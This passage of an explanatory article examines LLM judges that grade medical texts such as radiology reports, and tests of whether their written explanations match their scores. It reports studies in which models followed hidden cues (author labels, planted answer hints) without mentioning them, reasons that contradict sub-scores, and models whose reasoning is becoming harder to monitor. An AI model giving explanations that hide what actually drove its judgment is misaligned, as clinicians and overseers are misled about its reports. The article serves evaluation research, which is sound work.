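| Category | Reason | Sub-score | Radiologists' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | The reference does not mention the effusion | 1 | 1 |
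| Omitted finding | The candidate omits the changes after surgery | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong location | No finding is in the wrong place | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong severity | No finding has the wrong severity | 0 | 0 |
| False comparison | Neither report makes a comparison | 0 | 0 |
| Omitted comparison | Neither report makes a comparison | 0 | 0 |

Here the reasons and sub-scores agree, and both match the radiologists' judgments. Whether the training encourages this depends on what it rewards.

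The training reports came from GPT-4. For each of 1,000 real reports, Li's team asked it to write altered versions with few, several or many errors and to list the errors by category. This produced 3,968 candidates with error counts. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same pair of reports and a program gives each one a reward. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward has three parts:

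- The reasoning reward depends on whether the text addresses all six categories. A program checks this by searching for set phrases such as "Step 1: false prediction."
- The format reward requires a single block of reasoning and one valid number for each sub-score.
- The accuracy reward depends on how close the sub-scores and their total are to the counts from GPT-4.

For each sub-score, the accuracy reward is

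$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(\text{predicted} - \text{correct})^2}{2 \times 0.5^2}\right)$$

A correct count gets 1, and a count off by one gets about 0.14. As training proceeds, the program gives more weight to the categories where the model does worst. It also adjusts the size of each update to the difficulty of the pair.

The reward doesn't check whether a reason agrees with its sub-score. For the example pair, the model could write "Step 2: omission. The candidate omits nothing" and then give an omission count of 1. This answer would earn the full reward because the phrase search would find the category, the format is valid and the count is right. Training could still improve the reasons indirectly if writing accurate reasons helps the model reach accurate counts.

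In a second published example, the reasons don't match the sub-scores. Under false findings, the text lists congested blood vessels, a right pleural effusion and a mistaken statement about emphysema, which a reader would probably count as three errors, but the sub-score is 2. Under omissions, it lists a continuing improvement in edema and a remaining opacity, probably two errors, but the sub-score is 1. The radiologists' averages were 1.67 and 0.67, so the sub-scores are closer to them than the counts from the text are. This is the expected result of training that rewards accurate numbers regardless of what the text claims.

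On ReXVal, the total had a Kendall's tau of 0.73 with the radiologists' counts. The categories varied widely:

| Category | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| False finding | 0.65 |
| Omitted finding | 0.60 |
| Wrong severity | 0.57 |
| Wrong location | 0.47 |
| Omitted comparison | 0.24 |
| False comparison | 0.19 |

Clinicians should therefore give little weight to RadReason's explanations about comparisons with earlier examinations, even though these look just like its other explanations.

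Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the result. The model had a tau of 0.50 after ordinary training on examples and 0.69 after the basic form of reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. They did not train a version that gives sub-scores without reasons, so the accuracy reward alone might have produced the same gain. They also did not have anyone rate the reasons.

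### MedVAL: reasoning, errors and a level of risk

RadReason needs a reference report. MedVAL, which Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, instead compares an AI-written text with the text it was based on. For example, it can compare an AI-written impression, which summarizes the findings section of a radiology report, with the findings themselves. MedVAL can detect a summary that contradicts the findings. It does not use the image, so it can't detect a finding that both texts omit.

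The prompt asks for three things in a fixed order, starting with the reasoning. Next comes a numbered list of errors in categories such as fabricated claims, missing claims and overstated certainty. The model writes the risk level last:

| Level | Risk | What should happen to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no expert review needed |
| 2 | low | expert review optional |
| 3 | moderate | expert review required |
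| 4 | high | expert must rewrite it |

The levels are more useful to a clinician than a number such as 0.60 because each one corresponds to an action. But the model assigns the level without applying a formula to the list of errors, and a single error may justify level 2 or level 4.

In one published example, the findings rule out signs of pneumonia and mention calcium deposits in the wall of the aorta. The AI-written impression suggests pneumonia and places the deposits in the pulmonary artery. A physician listed these two errors and chose level 4, and so did GPT-4o after MedVAL training. The trained model reasoned that the errors "could affect clinical understanding and decision-making." The prompt defines level 3 in almost the same terms, as inconsistencies that could plausibly affect interpretation or decisions, so this reason doesn't explain why the model chose level 4 instead. Before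 training, GPT-4o had given the same impression level 2. It listed one error, that the impression wrongly ruled out an air space opacity, but the findings rule one out too.

MedVAL's training needs no physicians. A language model writes a clean output for each input and a second one with errors of a chosen severity δ, where 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 correspond to the four levels. A grading model then estimates the severity of both. In the main experiments GPT-4o did both jobs. The researchers kept a pair only if the estimates were close to the intended severities, which they measured with

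$$M = 1 - \frac{c^2 + (d - \delta)^2 + (d - c - \delta)^2}{6}$$

where *c* is the estimate for the clean output and *d* the estimate for the one with errors. They required *M* to be at least 0.9. Suppose the intended level is 3. If the grader rates the clean output correctly and gives the other level 2, *M* is about 0.96 and the pair stays. If the grader gives both outputs level 1, *M* is about 0.85 and the pair goes. The filter therefore tolerates an error of one level in one of the two outputs, and it does not check the reasoning or the list of errors. It kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples, which the researchers used to train other models and GPT-4o itself.

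To test the models, 12 physicians graded 840 AI-written outputs, most of which came from prompts that asked for errors. The outputs included 380 radiology texts, either impressions or simplified versions for patients. The rest were answers about medication, summaries of patients' questions, Spanish translations and notes of doctor-patient conversations.

Aali's team used F1 to measure agreement on the four levels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases of a level or assigns that level too often. Training raised the average F1 of five models from 0.37 to 0.51. The best model, GPT-4o, rose from 0.55 to 0.59. Agreement was higher when the researchers asked only whether a text was safe (levels 1 and 2) or unsafe (levels 3 and 4), with an average F1 of 0.83 after training. GPT-4o did not improve here. It missed about 17% of the unsafe texts before training and 21% after, though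 it raised fewer false alarms. Missed errors are more dangerous than false alarms for a clinician who skips texts that MedVAL calls safe.

The physicians agreed well with one another on the 90 outputs that more than one of them graded, so their grades are a reasonable standard. On those outputs, GPT-4o matched the majority about as well as a single physician did.

The physicians saw the input and the AI-written output, wrote their own list of errors and chose a level, but they did not judge MedVAL's reasoning. *MedVAL-Bench* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2026) describes the public dataset, which contains those lists and levels but no ratings of what a model wrote about the errors or levels. The agreement figures compare only the levels. A few examples place the model's error lists and reasoning beside the physicians' lists. They show that the two can match, but not how often.

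### GEMA-Score: an explanation compiled from several scores

*GEMA-Score* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues) combines a formula with a language model's judgments. Four agents grade each candidate report. The first extracts the diseases from the candidate and reference reports, along with their location, severity and certainty. The second matches the two sets and calculates an F1 for each of these four aspects. The third looks for faults in fluency, grammar and medical terminology. The fourth combines the results into a final score and writes an explanation.

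The formula gives clinical accuracy four times the weight of language:

$$\text{GEMA-Score} = 0.8 \times S_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.2 \times S_{\text{language}}$$

In the example pair, three of the four findings in each report match, which gives an F1 of 0.75. If the accuracy score were also 0.75 and the language were faultless, the result would be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80. A report with faultless language that got every finding wrong would score 0.20.

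The language score starts at 1. For each fault, the software subtracts 0.05 multiplied by the weight that the agent gives the fault's area. It then rounds the result to the nearest 0.2. With equal weights, three grammatical faults would lower the score to 0.95, which rounds back to 1. An explanation that listed those faults would be correct, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that they had lowered the final score.

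The explanation names false and omitted findings and comments on aspects such as location and severity. In an earlier version of the paper (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the last agent analyzes the scores before it writes the explanation, so the explanation can't influence them. This is less of a problem than with an ordinary judge that gives its score first, because the agent can draw on the intermediate results, and a reader with access to them could check the explanation. But the agent writes freely, and the method doesn't ensure that it mentions every mismatch that lowered the score.

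Zhang and colleagues report a tau of 0.69 between their scores and radiologists' assessments on ReXVal, and 0.45 on RadEvalX, a set of 100 chest X-ray examinations. On 60 CT reports, tau ranged from 0.34 to 0.76 depending on the language model. None of these figures measures the explanations, which the team presents as a way to make grading easier to verify.

| Software | What it writes first | What fixes the score | What its developers checked against physicians |
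|---|---|---|---|
| RadReason | reasons for six categories | the model writes six error counts, which a program adds up | error counts |
| MedVAL | reasoning, then a list of errors | the model chooses a risk level | risk levels |
| GEMA-Score | extracted findings, then scores, with the explanation last | a formula combines accuracy and language scores | scores |

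## Testing whether the explanation matches the score

RadReason, MedVAL and GEMA-Score measured agreement with physicians. That agreement can't show whether an explanation matches its score, because the physicians don't know what determined the software's score. Researchers have to test the software itself. They can check whether the explanation and the score agree, correct an error that the explanation names, edit the explanation before the model gives its score, or change a cue that should make no difference. Each test takes more effort than the one before, but the later ones can expose mismatches that the earlier ones miss.

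### Recounting the errors or guessing the score

When software calculates a score with a formula, anyone can recount the listed errors and recalculate it. This check would catch the mismatch in the earlier GREEN example, where the counts gave 0.50 and the listed errors gave 0.60, and in the published RadReason example, where the sub-scores don't match the text. A developer can run it on every output with almost no extra computation.

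When an LLM judge chooses the score itself, researchers can't check it by recounting errors. Instead, they can ask a second reader, either a person or another language model, to guess the score from the explanation alone. Suppose the judge names the same two errors, an omitted pneumothorax and a false effusion, for two candidate reports but scores them 0.60 and 0.35. The reader will guess about the same score for both, so at least one guess will be well off. Something other than the stated errors must have caused the difference between the judge's scores. Before the test, researchers should delete phrases such as "a mediocre report", which reveal the score without explaining what produced it.

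Sometimes the score itself is unstable. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate answers on a five-point scale and also compare the same answers in pairs. The ratings and the comparisons conflicted for 23% of the pairs, partly because a five-point scale is too coarse to separate some answers that the model can tell apart. Variation between repeated scores limits how accurately a reader can guess the score, so researchers should score each report several times and measure that variation.

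An explanation that passes the test could account for the score but may not describe what produced it. In the author-label case, the explanation would pass even though the label had lowered the score.

### Correcting an error and scoring again

If the omitted pneumothorax lowered the score, adding it should raise the score. Researchers can write "small left pneumothorax" into the candidate, leave everything else alone and run the software again. For software with a formula, they can calculate in advance how far the score should move. The CRIMSON column uses the severity weights from the earlier example:

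| Change to the candidate | GREEN score | CRIMSON score | RadMatch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Add the pneumothorax | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Delete the effusion | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Under GREEN, adding the pneumothorax removes an error and adds a match, which gives 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. Deleting the effusion only removes an error, which gives 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If GREEN still returned 0.60 after someone added the pneumothorax, the model must also have changed another part of its list, perhaps by counting a new error.

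For an LLM judge without a formula, researchers can predict only that the score should rise when they correct an error the explanation mentions. They then need to rule out other reasons for a rise. Scoring the unchanged report again shows how much the score varies by chance. Adding a sentence that is as long as the correction but corrects nothing shows whether the judge gives longer reports higher scores. Researchers can also correct an error that the explanation does not mention. If that raises the score, the explanation was incomplete.

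Researchers have run a rougher version of this test on medical exam questions, where the model gives an answer instead of a score. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions and asked them to name the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took one reasoning step at a time and blanked out the part of the question behind it. Three commercial models, including ChatGPT-5, changed their answers about 10% of the time.

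The other 77% or 90% of the stated reasons may still have played a part. Several findings often point to the same diagnosis, so a model that used all of them could give the same answer without one of them. Losing one finding can slightly change a score between 0 and 1 even when it wouldn't change a choice among a few options, so researchers should learn more from this test on report scores than on exam answers.

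Some of the changes that Bolla and colleagues counted may also be due to chance. When they repeated unchanged questions, the models gave the same answer only 73% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the model, and the researchers did not subtract this variation from the 23.3%. In their example about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, two of the three concepts that pass the test, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, are conclusions that the case description never states, so there was little to remove. Chance could also help explain why removals affected wrong answers (40%) more often than right ones (21%), since models tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong.

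*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to tests of this kind. It argues that a language model may ignore the question and answer from what it learned in training, and that a masked or artificial input can itself change how the model behaves. Both problems are smaller for report scores. A model can't have learned in training what one patient's reference report contains, and a corrected report still reads like an ordinary report, unlike a question with a blank in it. The paper also accepts that an explanation is unfaithful if it cites a finding the model ignores.

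A score that changes as predicted doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about medical reasoning in general. Adding the pneumothorax would raise the score whether or not the author label had also lowered it. The test therefore can't detect an influence that nobody has named, even when it confirms that a named error affected the score.

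### Editing the explanation before the score

When a judge writes its reasons first, researchers can stop it before it gives the score, change a sentence and let it continue. In the example, they would replace "The candidate omits the small left pneumothorax" with "The candidate reports the small left pneumothorax" and leave both reports unchanged. If the score rises toward the one the judge gives when the candidate really does report the pneumothorax, the judge is using its written reasons. If the score stays at 0.60, the sentence probably had little influence.

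*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or corrupted it, then checked whether the final answer changed.

The test is more informative for some software than for others. Editing a sentence in a finished GREEN answer would not change the score, because the program reads only the counts. The test would suit RadReason better, because RadReason writes its reasons before its sub-scores. It can't be used on GEMA-Score, which writes its explanation last.

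If the score stays the same after the explanation is edited, the result is hard to interpret. The model still has both reports in its input, so it may have detected that the new sentence is false and been right to ignore it. A changed score is clearer evidence, but only about the step from explanation to score. The edit wouldn't show whether a label had influenced the list of errors itself. Outside researchers also can't edit reasoning that a company hides from them.

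### Changing a cue that should not matter

To see how the author label affects the score, researchers have to delete or change the label and score both reports again without changing their text. If the score changes and the label doesn't appear in the explanation, the explanation is missing part of what determined the score.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can follow such cues without mentioning them, and Chen and colleagues found the same in 2025 in models trained to reason at length. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less text to examine.

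Afolabi and colleagues ran this test on medical answers. They took 100 exam questions, of which the models had answered 86% to 92% correctly, and added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models then chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. A model might reasonably use such a hint, but a faithful explanation should then mention it. The team also tried a subtler cue by adding three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. These had almost no effect on the models' answers, so there was little influence for the explanations to mention.

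Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested LLM judges directly, though not on medical text. Six models, all older than the current generation, chose the better of two answers to a factual question or the better of two short stories, and gave a brief reason. The researchers attached a made-up label to each text, such as "written by a human author" or "generated by a large language model", and then swapped the labels. They measured how much the swap changed the share of cases in which the judge chose the first text, and how often the reason mentioned the label. These are some of the results:

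| Labels | Judge | Texts | Change in choices (percentage points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human or AI author | GPT-4o | stories | 16 | 0% |
| human or AI author | Gemma 3 27B | stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| from 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | stories | 71 | 0% |
| from 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3 235B | factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3 235B | factual answers | 3 | 46% |

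The author labels are the most relevant to report scoring, and the six judges' explanations mentioned them in at most 2% of cases. A hospital that looked for bias by reading these explanations would have found almost none. In the last row, Qwen3 often mentioned the author's ethnicity although its choices hardly depended on it, so mentioning a cue doesn't prove that it influenced the choice. Each experiment used only 100 pairs, which makes shifts of a few points unreliable, but chance would not produce a shift of 45 or 71 points.

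Cue tests can find only the influences that researchers think to test. A judge whose scores don't change with author labels may still give higher scores to longer reports, or to reports written in the style of its own hospital.

### Cue invariance and writing the evidence first

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Riya Tapwal, Abhishek Kumar and Carsten Maple define what a judge would have to do to pass every test of this kind. They call a judge *cue-invariant* if, as long as the texts stay the same, changing the cues changes neither its verdicts nor its explanations:

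$$P(r \mid X, C) = P(r \mid X) \qquad\qquad E[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = E[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

Here *X* stands for the texts, *C* for the cues, *r* for the verdict and *e* for the explanation. The left-hand equation means that the cues do not change the probability of any verdict. The right-hand equation means that they do not change the average of φ(*e*) over many cases, where φ(*e*) is any measurable property of the explanation.

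Cue invariance differs from faithfulness. A judge that marks down AI-written reports is faithful but not cue-invariant if its explanations give AI authorship as the reason. If a judge grades by length alone but its explanations discuss missed findings, it is unfaithful even though its scores are invariant to author labels. The team treats cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

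Their experiments used summaries of general documents, on subjects from business to mathematics. The judge saw two summaries of one document and chose the better one or declared a tie. In most experiments a language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so a judge had little reason to prefer either. When two people compared 100 pairs, they called 94 and 92 of them ties. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program that copies sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

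| Condition | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Blind | no labels |
| Truth | the labels that the researchers treated as true |
| Flip | the same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | credible-looking badges with no information in them |
| Reveal-after | swapped labels, then the "true" ones after the first verdict |

A language model wrote both paraphrases, so even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them. The test still works because no label would change a cue-invariant judge's verdict.

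The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Each judged in three ways. For a direct verdict, the model chose a summary and explained the choice in two to four sentences. In the criteria version, the prompt also told it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, but still asked for the verdict before the explanation. The team's own proposal, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge write down its evidence first:

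1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the four criteria and quotes the words that support each note. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are now locked, so the judge can't change them or add to them. Using only the notes, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The scores add up to a verdict, and the judge explains it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

For the example pair, a note would quote "small left pneumothorax" from the reference and record that the candidate has no matching finding. Information that arrives after the notes are locked could still affect the scores, but not the evidence in the notes.

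The main result comes from the reveal-after condition. This is the percentage of verdicts that changed once the judge saw the "true" labels:

| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr 7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

The gap between 76–85% and 5–22% is large, and the criteria alone made almost no difference.

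### What the reveal experiment leaves open

The team's other counts make it doubtful that the labels caused all these changes. With direct verdicts, Mistral chose the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons, whether the labels it saw from the start were "true" or swapped. Yet 76% of its verdicts changed after the reveal. Zephyr shows the same pattern. A likely explanation is that small models often change their answer when someone corrects the information and asks again. Asking again without revealing anything could have tested this, but the researchers describe no such control.

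Ties may account for much of the evidence-first result. Even without labels, judges using this protocol called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, while judges giving direct verdicts never called a tie, although the published prompt allows it. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but a judge that nearly always returns a tie will rarely change its verdict when the labels change. The experiment can't show whether such a judge would still pick the better of two reports that differ in quality. The published prompt also shows the labels while the judge writes its notes, so the evidence isn't gathered blind to them.

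The study's main measure of anchoring, meaning how far verdicts follow the labels, is hard to interpret because it is a ratio:

$$\text{anchoring} = \frac{\text{shift toward the label}}{\text{shift toward the label} + \text{shift away from it} + \text{shift into ties}}$$

The ratio is 1.00 even if only one verdict in 1,000 moves, as long as it moves toward the label. With "true" labels, Qwen's direct verdicts shifted toward the label by 29 percentage points, for a ratio of 1.00. Under the evidence-first protocol, its verdicts shifted by 1 point toward the label and 0.3 points away from it, for a ratio of 0.77. The two ratios look similar, although one shift toward the label is 29 times the other. The ratio can also be 0 when labels strongly affect verdicts. When the labels were swapped, Zephyr's direct verdicts for the first summary rose from 51% to 100%, but they moved away from the label,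 so the ratio is 0, which would indicate no anchoring. The shifts themselves are a better guide, and with "true" labels they clearly favor the evidence-first protocol. Its verdicts shifted toward the label by at most 1 point, compared with 29 to 51 points for direct verdicts.

The reported change in the explanations is probably wrong. The team compared explanations written with and without misleading labels in cases where the verdict stayed the same. They defined the distance between two explanations *x* and *y* as

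$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, a measure from -1 to 1 of how alike two texts are once software has turned them into lists of numbers. They report average distances of 0.75 to 0.81. Solving for the similarity gives 1 - 2 × 0.75 = -0.50 and 1 - 2 × 0.81 = -0.62. Negative values are mathematically possible, but two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries share most of their subject and much of their vocabulary, so their similarity should be well above zero. If the researchers forgot to divide by 2, the similarities would be 0.19 to 0.25, which is low but more believable. In another experiment they report distances of 0.08 to 0.28, which correspond to similarities of 0.84 to 0.44, about what one would expect. The claim that judges largely rewrote their explanations because of the labels should therefore carry little weight.

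That other experiment gives better support for writing the evidence first. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text, which a judge might mistake for detail. This shifted verdicts toward the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points when the judge gave its verdict directly, by 9 to 14 points under the criteria prompt, and by at most 2 points under the evidence-first protocol. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone had similar effects. Telling a judge which criteria to use may even have made its verdicts more susceptible to such changes.

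The team gives no confidence intervals and did not repeat the experiments with different random seeds. With 1,000 comparisons per judge, however, sampling error alone could not explain the difference between 8% and 76%. The tables also contain errors. Zephyr's counts imply a shift of 49 points when the labels are swapped, but the published breakdown gives 21, and one row that should total 1,000 verdicts adds up to 1,005.

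The evidence-first protocol is a sensible design for medical reports, but it still needs testing on reports of different quality. It resembles RadMatch, which also records the findings before it grades them. Developers can deal with author labels more simply by deleting them before the judge sees the reports. Length and writing style are harder to hide, so recording the evidence first may matter more for them.

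### Can another language model spot an unfaithful explanation?

Rescoring thousands of altered reports takes time, so developers might prefer to have a second LLM judge read each explanation and flag the unfaithful ones. Mittal and Arike tested how well LLM judges find faults in written reasoning. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct, and had a language model replace one step with a plausible one that didn't follow. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini then acted as judges.

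When the judges saw the solution up to the altered step and had to say whether that step followed, they caught 83% to 95% of the faults. DeepSeek caught the most, but it also rejected 30% of the correct steps, compared with 10% for o4-mini. The judges did worse with a whole solution in which they had to find the fault themselves:

| Judge | Named the exact faulty step | Reported a fault in a correct solution |
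|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 68% | 40% |

A radiologist reading a judge's explanation would be in the second situation, with no one pointing out the doubtful sentence. At these rates, the second judge would wrongly flag roughly half of the sound explanations. The rates might be lower for explanations of report scores, because they are shorter than these solutions, which had a median of 13 steps.

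The judges were especially poor at noticing omissions. After the researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still rated completeness at about 3 out of 4. GPT-4.1, given the original solution and a list of the deleted steps, gave an average of 2.2. The size of the gap is uncertain because GPT-4.1's ratings are also a model's opinion, but the judges' ratings also correlated only weakly with GPT-4.1's across solutions. This suggests that judges may also miss faults in explanations of report scores, where the likely fault is an omission.

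Mittal and Arike use "faithfulness" to mean that the steps of the reasoning are valid and complete. An explanation could pass their test and still be unfaithful in the sense that it doesn't name what determined the score, as in the author-label case. Even a very capable second judge can't detect the label's influence from the explanation alone. It would have to see the score change when the label does.

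### What medical studies check

Medical studies of LLM judges mostly measure agreement with experts. Li and colleagues' scoping review of 134 health-care studies recorded 18 details of each, including the model, the grading criteria and whether the researchers had compared the judge with human experts. None of the 18 covered whether explanations matched scores, so the review can't show how many studies tested this. Thirteen of the studies reported simple agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

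*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) is a typical radiology example. GPT-5 graded patient-friendly summaries of radiology reports on criteria that included whether each summary preserved the facts. To validate the grades, two radiology residents rated 105 pairs of report impressions and summaries by the same criteria. This is a reasonable way to check whether GPT-5's grades are right, but it doesn't show why GPT-5 gave them.

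High agreement can also depend on how it is counted and which concepts are tested. In one of the reviewed studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. In another, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.78 for ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 for concepts the researchers had altered. Eight of the 134 studies used methods that the reviewers class as calibration, such as swapping the order of two answers to see whether the verdict changes. Swapping the order is a cue test, but it tests the verdict rather than the explanation.

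Some medical studies alter a text and score it again. *DongYuan* (2026) describes an LLM judge for answers about digestive disorders in combined Chinese and Western medicine. The researchers made two versions of each expert-approved answer, a paraphrase with the same facts and a fluent version with false medical details. The paraphrases' scores were stable, while the corrupted answers scored 38.3% lower overall. The drop was larger on the scale for invented content (47.0%) than on the one for safety and effectiveness (29.7%), where the researchers had planted subtle errors about when a treatment is unsafe. The judge's scores therefore responded to medical errors. To test its explanations as well, the researchers would have had to check whether the judge named the altered detail and whether restoring that detail alone brought the score back up.

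Radiology researchers have done similar work on scores. Jeong's team ran a cue test by changing the writing style of the reference reports. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* removed findings from reports and counted the errors again. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls the faithfulness of reasoning the clearest gap in evaluating clinical reasoning. The closest thing it offers to a solution is an experiment by Afolabi's team, which blanked out parts of exam questions and so tested explanations of answers rather than scores.

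Developers of report-scoring software could run the correction test on the 200 report pairs in ReXVal. They would correct an omission by copying a sentence from the reference into the candidate, and a false finding by deleting a sentence from the candidate. Scoring the original and one corrected version of each candidate five times would take 2,000 runs. A radiologist would only have to confirm that each edit changed one finding and nothing else.

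## Whether the software's reasons are the clinicians' reasons

Suppose a radiologist and an LLM judge both reject the candidate report in the example pair. The radiologist rejects it because it omits the pneumothorax, but the judge's explanation mentions only the effusion. A study that compared only their verdicts would record full agreement, yet a clinician who corrected the report using only the judge's explanation would delete the effusion and still leave out the pneumothorax.

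The judge's explanation is still faithful if the effusion did determine the score, but the judge applies a standard radiologists don't share. Tests of faithfulness can't detect this mismatch, because they compare the explanation with the software's behavior. To detect it, researchers have to compare the explanation with the reasons clinicians give for their verdict on the same text. Few have done so, and the most detailed comparison concerns chatbot answers to patients' questions, not radiology reports.

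### Finding incomplete medical answers

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether LLM judges can find answers that leave out something a patient needs to know. They called an answer incomplete if the omission could lead the patient to make an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. They used two datasets:

- MedExpert contains 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, each answered by five models. Clinicians listed the omissions in all 540 answers and rated the harm each could cause. An answer with nothing worse than a mild omission counted as complete, which left 34% incomplete.
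- HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, has lists of points that clinicians thought an answer to a given question should include. DeLucia's team selected 1,281 questions from laypeople, each with an "ideal" answer supplied by the dataset. An answer counted as complete if it covered at least 75% of the points, and 77% of the answers fell short.

The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM (a version of Llama with extra biomedical training) and GPT-5 Mini. Each graded the answers with three rubrics. The simplest was a three-point scale for whether an answer omitted something of great, little or no clinical significance. The second was a five-point scale, from an answer that omits an emergency warning to one that also anticipates later problems. The third was a checklist written for each question, and the score was the share of items the answer covered. Clinicians wrote the checklists that came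 with HealthBench, and a language model wrote those for MedExpert.

The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen incomplete answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two incomplete answers score 0.3 and 0.6 and two complete ones score 0.5 and 0.9. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC is 1 if every pair is in the right order, and guessing gives about 0.5.

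The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale did best. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers, which is no better than picking answers at random.

The researchers also tried adding graded examples and an instruction to search for omissions. On the three-point scale, this raised the share of incomplete HealthBench answers that Llama caught from 4% to 47%, mostly because Llama flagged far more answers, both complete and incomplete. DeLucia's team describe the AUC as flat, but in this test Llama's rose from 0.53 to 0.63 and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

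### Same verdict, different omissions

To compare reasons, the team gave GPT-5 Mini the question, the answer, the clinician's explanation and the judge's. The model labeled the overlap between the explanations as full, partial or absent. Full overlap meant that the judge had named all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns, even if it added many others. When both verdicts were "complete", full overlap meant that neither explanation named more than minor gaps.

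| Shared verdict | Comparisons | Full overlap | Partial overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 8,725 | 24.6% | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| Complete | 6,211 | 49.4% | about 1% | 49.3% |

One question was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician gave the answer 50% and the judge gave it 60%, so both rated it incomplete. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge's explanation instead listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and seek care, and on conditions such as preeclampsia that can make weightlifting unsafe. If software rewrote the answer to fix the omissions the judge listed, the new version would still lack the warning the clinician wanted.

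Where the verdicts differed, the judges passed 8,759 incomplete answers and flagged 3,440 complete ones. For 49% to 77% of the incomplete answers they passed, depending on the rubric, the judge's explanation did not mention the clinician's concern. Between 50% and 81% of the false alarms came from gaps that the clinician considered inessential. Adding examples to the three-point scale cut the share of explanations that did not mention the concern from 77% to 50%, but the share of cases in which the judge named the omission and dismissed it as minor rose by 27 percentage points. The examples helped the judges find omissions but not decide which ones mattered. Judgments of significance were also the weak point in RadMatch's audit.

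### How far to trust the 24.6%

The HealthBench verdicts came only partly from clinicians, who wrote the points, while DeLucia's team had GPT-4.1 decide which points each answer covered. Of the models in the original HealthBench paper, GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians best, but its F1 was 0.79, so it still made a fair number of mistakes. Oddly, 77% of answers labeled "ideal" turned out to be incomplete. The published detection rates imply that about 85% of the shared "incomplete" verdicts come from HealthBench, so the 24.6% mainly reflects these partly automated verdicts.

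Judges that used the clinicians' checklists on HealthBench reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93, because GPT-4.1 had applied the same checklists to produce the verdicts they were trying to match. DeLucia's team says it left these results out of the comparison of reasons, but it seems to have included them. Without them there could be at most 23,472 comparisons, and the four groups of verdicts add up to 27,135. Based on the same detection rates, about 30% of the shared "incomplete" verdicts come from judges that used the checklists. Including these judges probably raised the overlap, so it may be below 24.6% for the other judges.

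The method could make the overlap look too small in other ways. A clinician who has found one serious omission may not write down the rest. In the pregnancy case, advice on when to stop exercising is relevant, and the clinician might have agreed with it if asked. DeLucia and colleagues call most of the shared "incomplete" verdicts coincidental, but that is too strong, since the two explanations overlapped at least partly in 70% of them.

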